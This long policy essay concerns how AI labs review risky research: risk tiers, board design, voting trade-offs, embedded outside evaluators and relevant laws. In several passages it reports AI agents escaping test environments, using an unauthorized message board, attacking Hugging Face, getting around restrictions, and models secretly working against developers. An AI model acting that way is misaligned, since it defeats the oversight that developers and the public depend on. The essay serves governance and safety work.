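| A company's largest reinforcement learning run | Full committee and outside review | Nobody knows what the model will be able to do by the end | It is already at the top |

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to find out how it produces its answers. If they use a small model that thousands of people already have, a review could prevent hardly any harm. They should still answer the same few screening questions as everyone else, because "interpretability" describes only the purpose of the research, which could also involve a frontier model with internet access.

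The persuasion study is the most disputed case. China might send it to government experts if the model could influence public opinion. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in April 2025 by dropping persuasion from the main risks in its Preparedness Framework. In Fortune (2025), Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrading of deception a mistake, while an unnamed safety researcher thought OpenAI could reasonably deal with malicious persuasion through its terms of service. Those terms might deter some customers, but they do not govern what the company's own researchers test or publish. Delegated review seems enough for an ordinary study, since the harm is likely to be gradual and the main decision is what to release. The IRB would separately oversee the protection of volunteers.

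A small deceptive model should be easy to approve, or safety researchers will waste weeks explaining that it can't do any harm. The notice should record who can copy the model, when the team will delete it, and how the team will check for side effects like those in the insecure-code experiment. The team needs to submit a new application if it later wants to repeat the experiment on a frontier model.

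Dangerous-capability tests are hard to review one at a time because a laboratory may need to run them every week. A committee could approve a test environment once, along with the monitoring and the conditions for stopping, and let staff reuse it without another meeting. The committee would name the strongest model the approval covers. A more capable model would need a new escape test first, because it might get past barriers that contained earlier models.

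The largest training run gets the strictest review partly because it meets nearly every trigger, including high capability, access to tools, and a result the company will build on for months, and partly because so many people inside the company want it to go ahead. A reviewer who finds a serious fault may have to delay the company's next product.

### Underestimates and split projects

The researchers on a project usually know the most about it and have the most to lose from a delay. They can understate its hazards without lying. For example, someone who has worked safely with a model for a year will naturally describe the next experiment as routine.

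A laboratory can reduce the problem by asking factual questions on the form, such as "Can the model send a request to any computer outside this cluster?", rather than asking for an opinion on whether the project is high-risk. The request for computing time may already contain the answer, in which case the laboratory can automatically compare it with the form and refuse to start a job whose settings don't match. "Don't know" should count as yes, as it does for OpenAI's capability thresholds. Testers can also underestimate a model's ability by not trying hard enough, so METR wants them to make the kind of effort that a malicious person with full access to the model would.

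Dividing a project among teams can also hide its hazard. Suppose one team builds a set of hacking tasks, another writes software that gives a model a command line, and a third trains a model on whatever tasks are available. Each could honestly report that its own work is harmless. The review should therefore cover the combined system, and the team that assembles it should have to submit it for review. When several Chinese institutions share a listed project, the lead institution applies for expert review on behalf of all of them, which is a reasonable way to prevent each from reporting only its share.

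Developers can also split work over time. If a rule requires review whenever a training run uses four times as much compute as the previous run, a developer can triple compute twice without triggering a review, even though the last run uses nine times as much as the first. METR's template avoids this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through the full evaluation, so the second tripling would trigger a review. The template counts *effective* compute, which also includes gains from better algorithms.

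### When should a project be reviewed again?

METR's template also requires a new evaluation at least every six months, because developers can improve a finished model without another large training run. China uses the same interval for follow-up checks on listed projects. Six months is sensible for slow changes but far too long for an agent in training. At OpenAI in 2026, less than two months passed between the first signs that agents were using an unauthorized message board and the attack on Hugging Face.

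Certain events should therefore reopen a review whatever the date. A laboratory could start with these:

- The team switches to a stronger model, or gives the same model a new tool or wider network access.
- The model succeeds at a dangerous task that no earlier model had managed.
- The model tries to get around a restriction, even if it fails.
- Someone wants to use the model or its output for another purpose, such as training a different model.

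The team doesn't always have to wait for a committee meeting. If a model unexpectedly solves a hard hacking task at midnight, the person on duty can cut its network access and let the rest of the run continue until a reviewer looks at the result. A delegated reviewer could settle many of these cases the next morning.

Projects should also be able to move to lighter review. NIH found that some of the worries behind its early rules on genetic research were exaggerated, and an AI laboratory will probably learn that some of its first worries were too. Suppose that 50 small deceptive models have gone through the notice procedure without causing trouble. The laboratory could then exempt models of that size and kind, and use the time saved to review a larger, untested model.

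## Who should decide, and who can check the decision?

A laboratory that has sorted its projects into risk tiers still has to decide who can reject projects in each tier. This is easy for the lower tiers, where almost any experienced colleague can approve a small study. The choice matters more in the top tier, where a wrong approval could hurt thousands of people and a wrong refusal could keep the company from releasing its next product.

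Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, divide the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions, and its resources. They focus on leading AI companies and large-scale harm to life. They don't recommend a single design, and they see a board as an extra layer of protection that mostly supports or repeats work others in the company should already be doing.

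### Designing the board

A board can advise the company's directors, oversee releases and publications, help assess particular risks, check whether the company's risk management works, interpret its ethical principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. Advice to directors can influence big decisions, such as how much to spend on safety research, but directors who care mainly about profit can ignore it. Schuett and colleagues call the decision to deploy a model "a decisive moment", but after the incidents of 2026 a board also needs to rule on training runs and tests. However, other teams may look less hard for problems if they expect the board to find them. The board can limit this by refusing to start its review until the team has finished its own assessment.

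The legal structure determines how easily the company can get rid of the board. An internal board consists of employees, who know the company and can find things out quickly. But managers can disband it, and a member who opposes a profitable project may suffer for it. An external board is a separate organization whose contract with the company can make the board's decisions binding. It may also work for several companies and learn from all of them. But few companies want to give away that much power, and outsiders take longer to understand the company. A company that breaks the contract also usually just has to pay compensation, which is little use to the victims of an epidemic. For catastrophic hazards, the board therefore needs some practical control too, such as a computing cluster that can't start a job without the board's recorded approval.

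The power could also go to a committee of directors, who outrank the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of its controlling nonprofit, works this way. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, calls the July escape the most significant test yet of the nonprofit's oversight. Directors have the authority, but most work part-time and rely on managers to tell them what is happening.

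A board can fail because of who its first members are, as Google's did in 2019. A committee with enough time to vet candidates makes this less likely. After that, the board can choose its own new members, so that management can't gradually replace critics with friends. Schuett and colleagues think that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and that nobody should lose their seat over a decision they made. They also note that a larger board can handle more cases and bring in more points of view, but qualified people are scarce.

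Reviewers need more time when the hazard is severe. Axon's old board had only two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between, and paid members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting. That schedule may be enough to discuss a drone, but not to follow a training run that changes every day. Following one requires a full-time member, who may come to depend on the salary.

Voting rules can decide the outcome when a vote is close. If seven members of a ten-person board attend, four votes are a majority of those present, but a majority of the whole board takes six. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum or a large required majority can leave a board unable to act. If a run needs the board's approval, a board that can't agree stops the run, but if the board has to vote to stop it, the run continues. Requiring approval is much safer when the hazard is catastrophic. The board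 also needs to be able to meet at short notice. Meta's Oversight Board normally gives eight weeks' notice of a meeting in person, and two days for a remote one unless there is an emergency.

A board is most likely to be compromised through its funding or its information. A company that pays its board each year can threaten to stop, so Meta funds the trust behind its Oversight Board (which has a budget of about $20 million a year) several years ahead. Information is harder to protect. Managers can leave things out, send them late, or bury them in a long document, sometimes without meaning to. Schuett and colleagues expect managers' reports to be too positive and whistleblowers' reports perhaps too negative, and advise boards to compare several sources. For a dangerous run, the board should be able to read the monitoring records itself and order its own escape test.

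### Three ways to decide

A committee can advise the chief executive, decide by majority vote, or give each member a veto. If it only advises, the chief executive remains responsible. The chief executive sees the whole company and can act fast, but also has to answer to investors. A majority vote stops one unusually nervous or careless member from deciding alone. If each member has a veto, everyone has to be satisfied before the work can start.

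A small example shows the trade-off, using invented numbers because companies don't publish how often their reviewers are wrong. Suppose that each of three reviewers approves 20% of hazardous projects and objects to 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If each reviewer has a veto, a hazardous project gets through only when all three approve it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the time. A safe project gets through 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, of the time. For the advisory committee, suppose that the members vote by majority, and that the chief executive always accepts a yes but overrules half of the noes.

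| Rule | Hazardous projects wrongly approved | Safe projects wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Advice to the chief executive | 55.2% | 1.4% |
| Majority vote | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| A veto for each reviewer | 0.8% | 27.1% |

If 100 projects reach the committee and 20 of them are hazardous, a majority vote lets about two of the hazardous ones through and blocks about two safe ones. Vetoes nearly always stop all 20 but also block about 22 of the 80 safe projects. Blocking roughly ten more safe projects for each extra hazardous one stopped would be unreasonable for ordinary research, but could be worthwhile if the hazard is an epidemic. The team can also often fix whatever worried the reviewer and resubmit a blocked project.

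The 0.8% figure assumes that the reviewers err independently. If all three read the same briefing from the team that wants the run, and half of the time this makes them reach the same verdict, the chance of wrongly approving a hazardous project rises to 10.4%, the same as for a majority vote among three independent reviewers. If they always reach the same verdict, the chance is 20%, the same as with a single reviewer.

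Shared incentives do similar damage. If two of the three reviewers badly want the run to go ahead and approve 90% of hazardous projects, while the third still approves 20%, then 16.2% of hazardous projects get through when each reviewer has a veto. That is only slightly better than the 20% the third reviewer would approve alone. OpenAI's rule for training runs could end up like this, because two of the people with a veto lead research. Still, a majority vote would be far worse, letting through 84.6% of hazardous projects, because the two enthusiasts would usually outvote the skeptic.

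A company can make its reviewers' vetoes more independent with little extra work. One reviewer could examine the escape test, another could search the monitoring records, and a third could talk to the engineers. All three could write down their verdicts before discussing them. At least one should report to someone who doesn't want the run to go ahead.

### Insiders and outsiders

Employees know what a model did last week and which colleague understands the network settings. They can respond to an alarm at midnight, and the company can show them confidential information. Outsiders start without these advantages. The METR and Redwood Research investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they acknowledged that these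 agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong.

Secrecy is also a problem. Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff, and in November METR reported that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed a lot from the published version. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a defense by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up. Both reasons are believable, but a reader can't tell whether a given cut protects the public or the company's lead.

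The argument for outside reviewers is that an insider's salary, friendships and career all depend on the company. But outsiders can also lose independence through the terms they accept. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

Outside testers have also usually arrived too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can see those procedures by testing the model. The paper proposes an *embedded evaluator*, an outsider who works inside the company with the same access as an employee.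 Apollo Research does this kind of work and stands to gain from the idea, but the incidents of 2026 support the argument.

Companies reasonably want time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI made this one of seven principles for assessors in September. The research group Transluce similarly promises, in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, to give developers advance notice of serious flaws when this is likely to reduce harm, but it keeps its freedom to publish. A fixed deadline would help, since a company with unlimited time to fix a flaw can delay the report forever.

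The best mix of insiders and outsiders depends on how long the decision can wait. Only somebody on duty inside the company can stop an agent that is attacking a server right now. A large training run takes months to plan, so there is plenty of time to ask an outsider.

### Appeals, dissent and money

If vetoes block a quarter of safe projects, teams will want to appeal. But if the chief executive can overturn a veto on appeal, the veto is only advice. Schuett and colleagues suggest that the directors could overrule an ethics board only by the same majority that the board needed for its decision, which would at least make overruling it harder.

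Even a neutral appeal can undo most of the benefit of a veto. In the example above, suppose an appeals panel releases 80% of the safe projects that a veto blocked and 10% of the hazardous ones. The share of safe projects blocked falls from 27.1% to 5.4%, but the share of hazardous projects approved rises from 0.8% to 10.7%. Both figures are worse than under a simple majority vote. The panel would do better to hear an appeal only when the team has new evidence or a new safeguard, and to keep the project on hold in the meantime.

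Engineers should also be able to appeal when they think the reviewers have approved something dangerous. They need someone to tell and some protection afterwards. A board can take these reports if employees trust it and at least one member knows how to handle them. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, forbids companies from punishing staff responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger of catastrophe. It also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

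OpenAI recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some kind of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. The firings may have been justified, since a company has to be able to punish dangerous leaks, but they still give the employees' former colleagues a good reason to say less to the next assessor.

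Owning company stock is the most obvious conflict of interest for a reviewer. If a reviewer owns $20 million of stock and a delay would lower the price by 5%, a veto costs that reviewer $1 million on paper. The conflict grows as a company prepares to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic is doing. A rule against reviewers owning any stock would exclude most senior employees, because technology companies commonly pay them partly in shares. A more practical rule would require at least one person with a veto to own none. Outside reviewers also have conflicts, including fees, the hope of another contract, and the possibility of a job at the company.

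### OpenAI's four assessors

On September 12 Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to bring in outside evaluators, and said they would have "employee-like access". In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. The organizations will examine training and internal use, which earlier outside tests mostly missed.

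| Assessor | What it will examine | Extent | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run in the first phase; a study of OpenAI's monitors may follow | Findings, subject to redaction |
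| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, then about eight more in early 2027 | Findings, except results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its team can see training data, records from parts of the training process, and intermediate versions of models. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that this access covers only the models, periods and questions both sides have agreed on. OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. It can also remove confidential evidence from the reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*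 (2026) calls the group's right to explain these limits publicly an essential part of the deal.

The rules about conversations are stricter. If, for example, an engineer tells Apollo's team that somebody switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantial.

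Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An assessor who could search those messages might have connected the warning signs that different teams saw before the July attack. Korbak, who had recently lost his job at OpenAI but had seen how outside investigators worked there, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

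OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That is fair for a pilot, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because the terms plainly fall short of the access Altman promised. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". According to the same article, Transluce also said it did not have employee-level access.

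Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, which is useful but close to ordinary contract work. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests some independence, but an assessor that helps fix a training run will find it awkward to criticize the result.

These agreements are still an improvement, because METR can choose what to look for within its run and Apollo can publish an unwelcome conclusion. But the assessors can only report, so if one of them finds a dangerous fault, somebody at OpenAI still has to decide whether to stop.

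### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic moved further on its own pledge in September, when it named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. The two companies expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. With that much money involved, outsiders may wonder how strongly Accenture will challenge Anthropic.

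Anthropic took the more important step on October 15, when it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff can talk to them much as they would to a colleague. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

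Other evaluators get less access. Those in Anthropic's lowest tier do narrow studies and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that METR is the only organization in the top tier so far.

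Anthropic says that an evaluator must not own a stake in the company or depend on it financially. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR keeps the team's work secret even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the comparison isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

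Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both initially wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during negotiations. METR probably had a strong bargaining position because few organizations can do this work. A newer evaluator might have to accept worse terms.

### What the law adds

Companies can change or drop everything they do voluntarily, so it matters which of these checks the law requires.

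| Rule | Binding? | Training and testing | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only indirectly | Yes, through disclosure | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Largely exempt before a model reaches the market | In some cases | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | No, but it helps companies show that they comply with the Act | Yes, for models on their way to the market | Partly | Yes |
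| Illinois's audits | From 2028 | Probably only if the company's own policy does | Probably only if the company's own policy does | Yes |
| White House accord | No | If the company lets assessors look there | If the company lets assessors look there | Yes |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk from using their models internally. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which is a small sum for the largest companies. The law doesn't require developers to get permission before starting a training run or to have an outside audit.

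Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but they first decide which events count. In its governance framework, OpenAI describes how its response teams decide whether an event is a safety incident, how severe it is, and then whether the law requires a report. Most of the legal categories involve injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal might not qualify.

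California can also sue, as it did in November when it took OpenAI to court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order a company to hand over documents, which none of the embedded assessors can do. But lawsuits are slow, and this one began months after the attack.

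The EU AI Act exempts models that exist solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It isn't clear whether that exception would cover an agent that was supposed to stay in a test environment but got out. Internal use can fall under the Act if, for example, it affects people's rights or is essential to a product the company sells. Once one of the most powerful general-purpose models is on the market, its developer must assess and reduce serious risks, including those from the model's development.

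Companies that sign the Code of Practice, which fills in the details of the Act, agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and in most cases to bring in independent evaluators before release. The code therefore covers some research that the Act alone does not, provided that the company means to sell the model in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused. Neither document does much to restrict a laboratory that trains a dangerous model purely as an experiment.

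Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. These could close the biggest gap in California's law, which doesn't currently require anyone independent to check whether a company follows its own framework. How much the audits achieve will depend on the standard auditors use. If they use the company's own policy, and that policy applies only from a model's release, even a perfect audit would miss a dangerous training run.

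The White House accord, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, is broader and weaker. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. OpenAI says its four November agreements support its commitments under the accord. In that sense the accord already covers training and internal use at OpenAI, but only because OpenAI chose to have assessors examine them. A company that gave its auditor much less to examine would face bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger, but no legal penalty under the accord.

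## Does prior review make research safer, and what does it cost?

Vetoes and outside assessors are worthwhile only if they make research safer, and there is little evidence that prior review does so. People also mean different things by successful review. It might prevent harm, lead a team to change a project (for example, by disconnecting a model from the internet), or alert somebody to a hazard earlier, whether or not anyone acts on it. Preventing harm matters most, but it is nearly impossible to measure when the harm is a rare catastrophe.

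### Counting accidents that didn't happen

Suppose that one unreviewed project in 10,000 causes a serious accident, and that review halves the rate. A laboratory could test this by randomly assigning projects to review or no review and counting the accidents. For rare events, each group needs roughly 7.84 × (*p* + *q*) / (*p* − *q*)² projects, where *p* and *q* are the two accident rates. (The 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.) With rates of 0.0001 and 0.00005, each group needs about 470,000 projects. A laboratory that runs 1,000 projects a year would need more than 900 years to finish the trial, and would have to leave half of its most dangerous work unreviewed.

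Existing records cannot replace a trial, because laboratories send their most hazardous projects to review. Reviewed projects could therefore have more accidents than others even if review makes them safer, just as people in hospital die more often than people at home.

Smaller and more common events are much easier to study. If agents try to get around a restriction in 10% of runs, and review halves that, a trial needs only about 430 runs in each group to detect the difference. But the result is useful only if fewer attempts also mean fewer catastrophes, which may not be true if the precaution stops clumsy attempts but not skillful ones.

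### What is known about IRBs

American universities have had institutional review boards (IRBs) for half a century, so the best evidence on prior review should come from them. Abbott and Grady (2011) systematically reviewed 43 empirical studies of American boards. The studies covered how the boards were organized, how long they took and how much their decisions varied, but none measured whether the boards protected participants. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) summarizes a wider literature in which critics complain of bureaucracy, inefficiency and inconsistent decisions. It also cites surveys suggesting that people generally consider the boards useful and necessary, though this doesn't show that the boards are effective.

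Inconsistency between review boards is well documented. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues reported on seeking approval for the same low-risk study at 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study from review and another rejected it as too risky. Most of the others required full board review, though some accepted expedited review. The applications took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months, or roughly 109 hours per clinic.

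The exemption and the rejection can't both have been right. Since 2020 the Common Rule has required most of the multi-site American studies it covers to use a single board. This avoids much repeated review, but disagreements between boards no longer come to light in those studies.

Regulators don't know much more. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that the health department oversees about 2,300 boards but inspects few of them. One of the department's agencies aims for only three or four routine inspections a year. The Food and Drug Administration averages about 133 a year, covering 13% of the organizations that run the boards, according to Policy & Medicine's *FDA and HHS Need to Improve Tracking and Monitoring of IRBs* (2023). Both agencies rely largely on the boards to report their own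 violations, according to *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a critique by the philanthropic funder Arnold Ventures.

Even an inspection mostly checks whether a board follows the rules, not whether its reviews make anyone safer. GAO therefore recommended that the department look for ways to measure effectiveness, and the department agreed. In March 2023, when the Common Rule was more than 30 years old, a federal advisory committee spent a large part of a meeting on the recommendation, according to PRIM&R's *Statement on Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections Addressing IRB Effectiveness* (2023).

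None of this proves that IRBs are useless. Hardly anyone would now propose a study like the one at Tuskegee, and IRBs may be part of the reason, but so may the consent laws, journals, lawyers and changes in medical training that arrived in the same decades.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University started its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to consider the risks to society that an IRB leaves out. Researchers can't receive their grant until they have completed the review. The main funder involved is the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

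Researchers first add a short statement to their grant application describing what could go wrong, who could suffer, and what they will do about it. A template provides examples and questions, such as whose interests the project leaves out. A panel from several disciplines then comments on the proposed precautions, requests missing details and adds risks the researchers overlooked. The team responds, sometimes more than once. If the panel still thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, it tells the team why and informs the funder.

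The first round covered 41 proposals. Of the 35 for small seed grants, the panel sent ten (29%) back to the researchers for more work. In a survey afterwards, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to go through it again. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who helped found the ESR, says in Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that he had expected complaints about red tape.

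These are good results for a new committee. But the people who ran the ESR also ran the survey, and respondents might have answered favorably because they wanted another grant. Even if a researcher honestly says that a review changed the project, the change may not have reduced any harm, for example if it added an unread warning to the user manual rather than a new safeguard.

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from more than 250 researchers. Stanford HAI (2024) reported these figures in a letter to the National Science Foundation, which had asked for advice on research ethics. The staff record which risks come up in each proposal:

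| Risk | Share of HAI projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Worsening existing inequities | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Errors by the model or tool | 34% |
| Excluding affected communities from the work | 26% |
| Mistakes by users | 23% |

Many of these risks are real, but a category that fits 80% of projects doesn't help much in deciding which ones need a closer look. The table also shows how often people raised each risk but not how likely or severe it was, so a slightly biased tutoring program counts as much as a tool for designing poisons.

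One team wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic, and realized from the examples in the template that someone could use it to find toxic ones. They promised to publish the tool's intended uses and to monitor how people used it. The panel wanted stronger measures because the tool would attract malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the ESR for more help. The ESR then began to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

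The Stanford team noticed this hazard before receiving the grant, whereas the makers of the drug-discovery software noticed much the same one only after they had a list of nerve agents. Stanford HAI chose the example for a letter recommending this kind of review, so it is probably one of the best examples. The letter doesn't give the number of projects the panel advised against, or of teams that kept their promises once they had the money.

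### The NeurIPS statements

The NeurIPS conference tried a much lighter method. From 2020, every paper had to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. Researchers with very theoretical papers could write that the requirement didn't apply to them.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words, about one paragraph, and the shortest was "Not applicable". About 10% of all papers, and 25% of theory papers, opted out in this way. Authors used words related to "positive" more often than words related to "negative", although counting words is a crude measure of candor. The paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 had a statement of more than 4,000 words on topics such as misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly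 on that analysis.

Researchers' accounts help explain why most statements were short. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper. The vast majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it without help from outside the team. More than three-quarters of those who had submitted thought the conference ignored the statements when choosing papers. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think about the question. The sample was small and self-selected, so it is better evidence of the range of reactions than of how common each was.

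In 2021, after one year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. One of its many items is whether the authors discussed potential negative impacts. The NeurIPS (2025) rules still didn't require a separate section. Ashurst and colleagues reasonably think that one year with little guidance was too short a test. They also note that the conference set no standard of quality and gave authors little reason to do more than the minimum. More time alone wouldn't have fixed either problem.

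### Do ethics reviewers agree?

NeurIPS introduced ethics reviewers in 2020, the same year as the impact statements. Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 otherwise strong papers went to ethics advisers that year because technical reviewers had raised concerns. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic data.

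An experiment at the NeurIPS 2021 conference incidentally provided one of the best tests of whether people notice the same ethical problems, because it sent 882 papers to two independent committees. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that one committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the committees agreed more often than chance, but whether a paper was flagged still depended mostly on which committee read it.

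The specialists disagreed too. Judging by their reports, when two ethics reviewers examined a flagged paper, both found a problem in about 39% of cases, neither did in 35%, and only one did in the remaining 26%. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers that they merely thought were badly presented. Late in the process, the organizers ran keyword searches and found papers that nobody had flagged, including some that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

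Bengio and colleagues describe the review as educational rather than prohibitive. Of the 9,122 papers submitted to the main conference that year, eight had to meet ethical conditions before acceptance, and all eight were eventually accepted. The conference rejected one other paper on ethical grounds because its authors couldn't have made the necessary changes in time.

### What happens when the reviewers have gone

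A conference can insist on changes only while the authors still want it to accept their paper. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied what authors do after their paper is rejected or they withdraw it. They used papers submitted to ICLR, another large AI conference, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. They found later public versions of 446 rejected or withdrawn papers that reviewers had flagged for ethics, and compared each by hand with the version submitted to ICLR.

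The authors had changed nothing related to the concern in 217 cases. In another 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a discussion of harms. They had changed the methods or procedures in question in only 76 cases (17%), for instance by removing names from data, adding a safety test or restricting access to a model. The researchers also read 25 complete review histories and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

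The 17% could be too high as a measure of the reviewers' influence, because some authors may have changed their methods for other reasons. It could also be too low, because the study would miss anyone who abandoned a dangerous project in response to a flag, and it excludes accepted papers, where the conference had the most power. Only three authors agreed to be interviewed. But the main result is hard to explain away, and it shows that a laboratory that approves a project on conditions needs to check later whether the team met them.

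Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics review before researchers collect data, and want authors to confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit. Stanford's review already happens before data collection. Teams are still waiting for their grants at that point, so they can choose another dataset instead of defending one they have spent a year building.

### Time, delay and research that nobody does

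Reviewers' time is the easiest burden to see. NeurIPS needed 105 ethics reviewers in 2021, and they often had to read whole papers because the authors' checklists weren't enough. By 2023, it had 396 reviewers for 502 flagged papers (NeurIPS, 2023). Applicants' time is harder to count because it rarely appears in a committee's budget. In the Veterans Affairs study, the research project's staff spent the 4,680 hours.

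Delays caused by review can matter more than the hours spent on it. In 2007 the federal regulator OHRP objected to a program in Michigan that had intensive-care staff follow a short checklist when inserting catheters. Published results showed that bloodstream infections had fallen by up to 66%. The IRB at Johns Hopkins University, where the lead researcher worked, had considered the project exempt, but OHRP decided that it needed proper review and consent. The hospitals stopped collecting data until OHRP relented in early 2008. The interruption protected nobody, and it could have discouraged other hospitals from trying the checklist.

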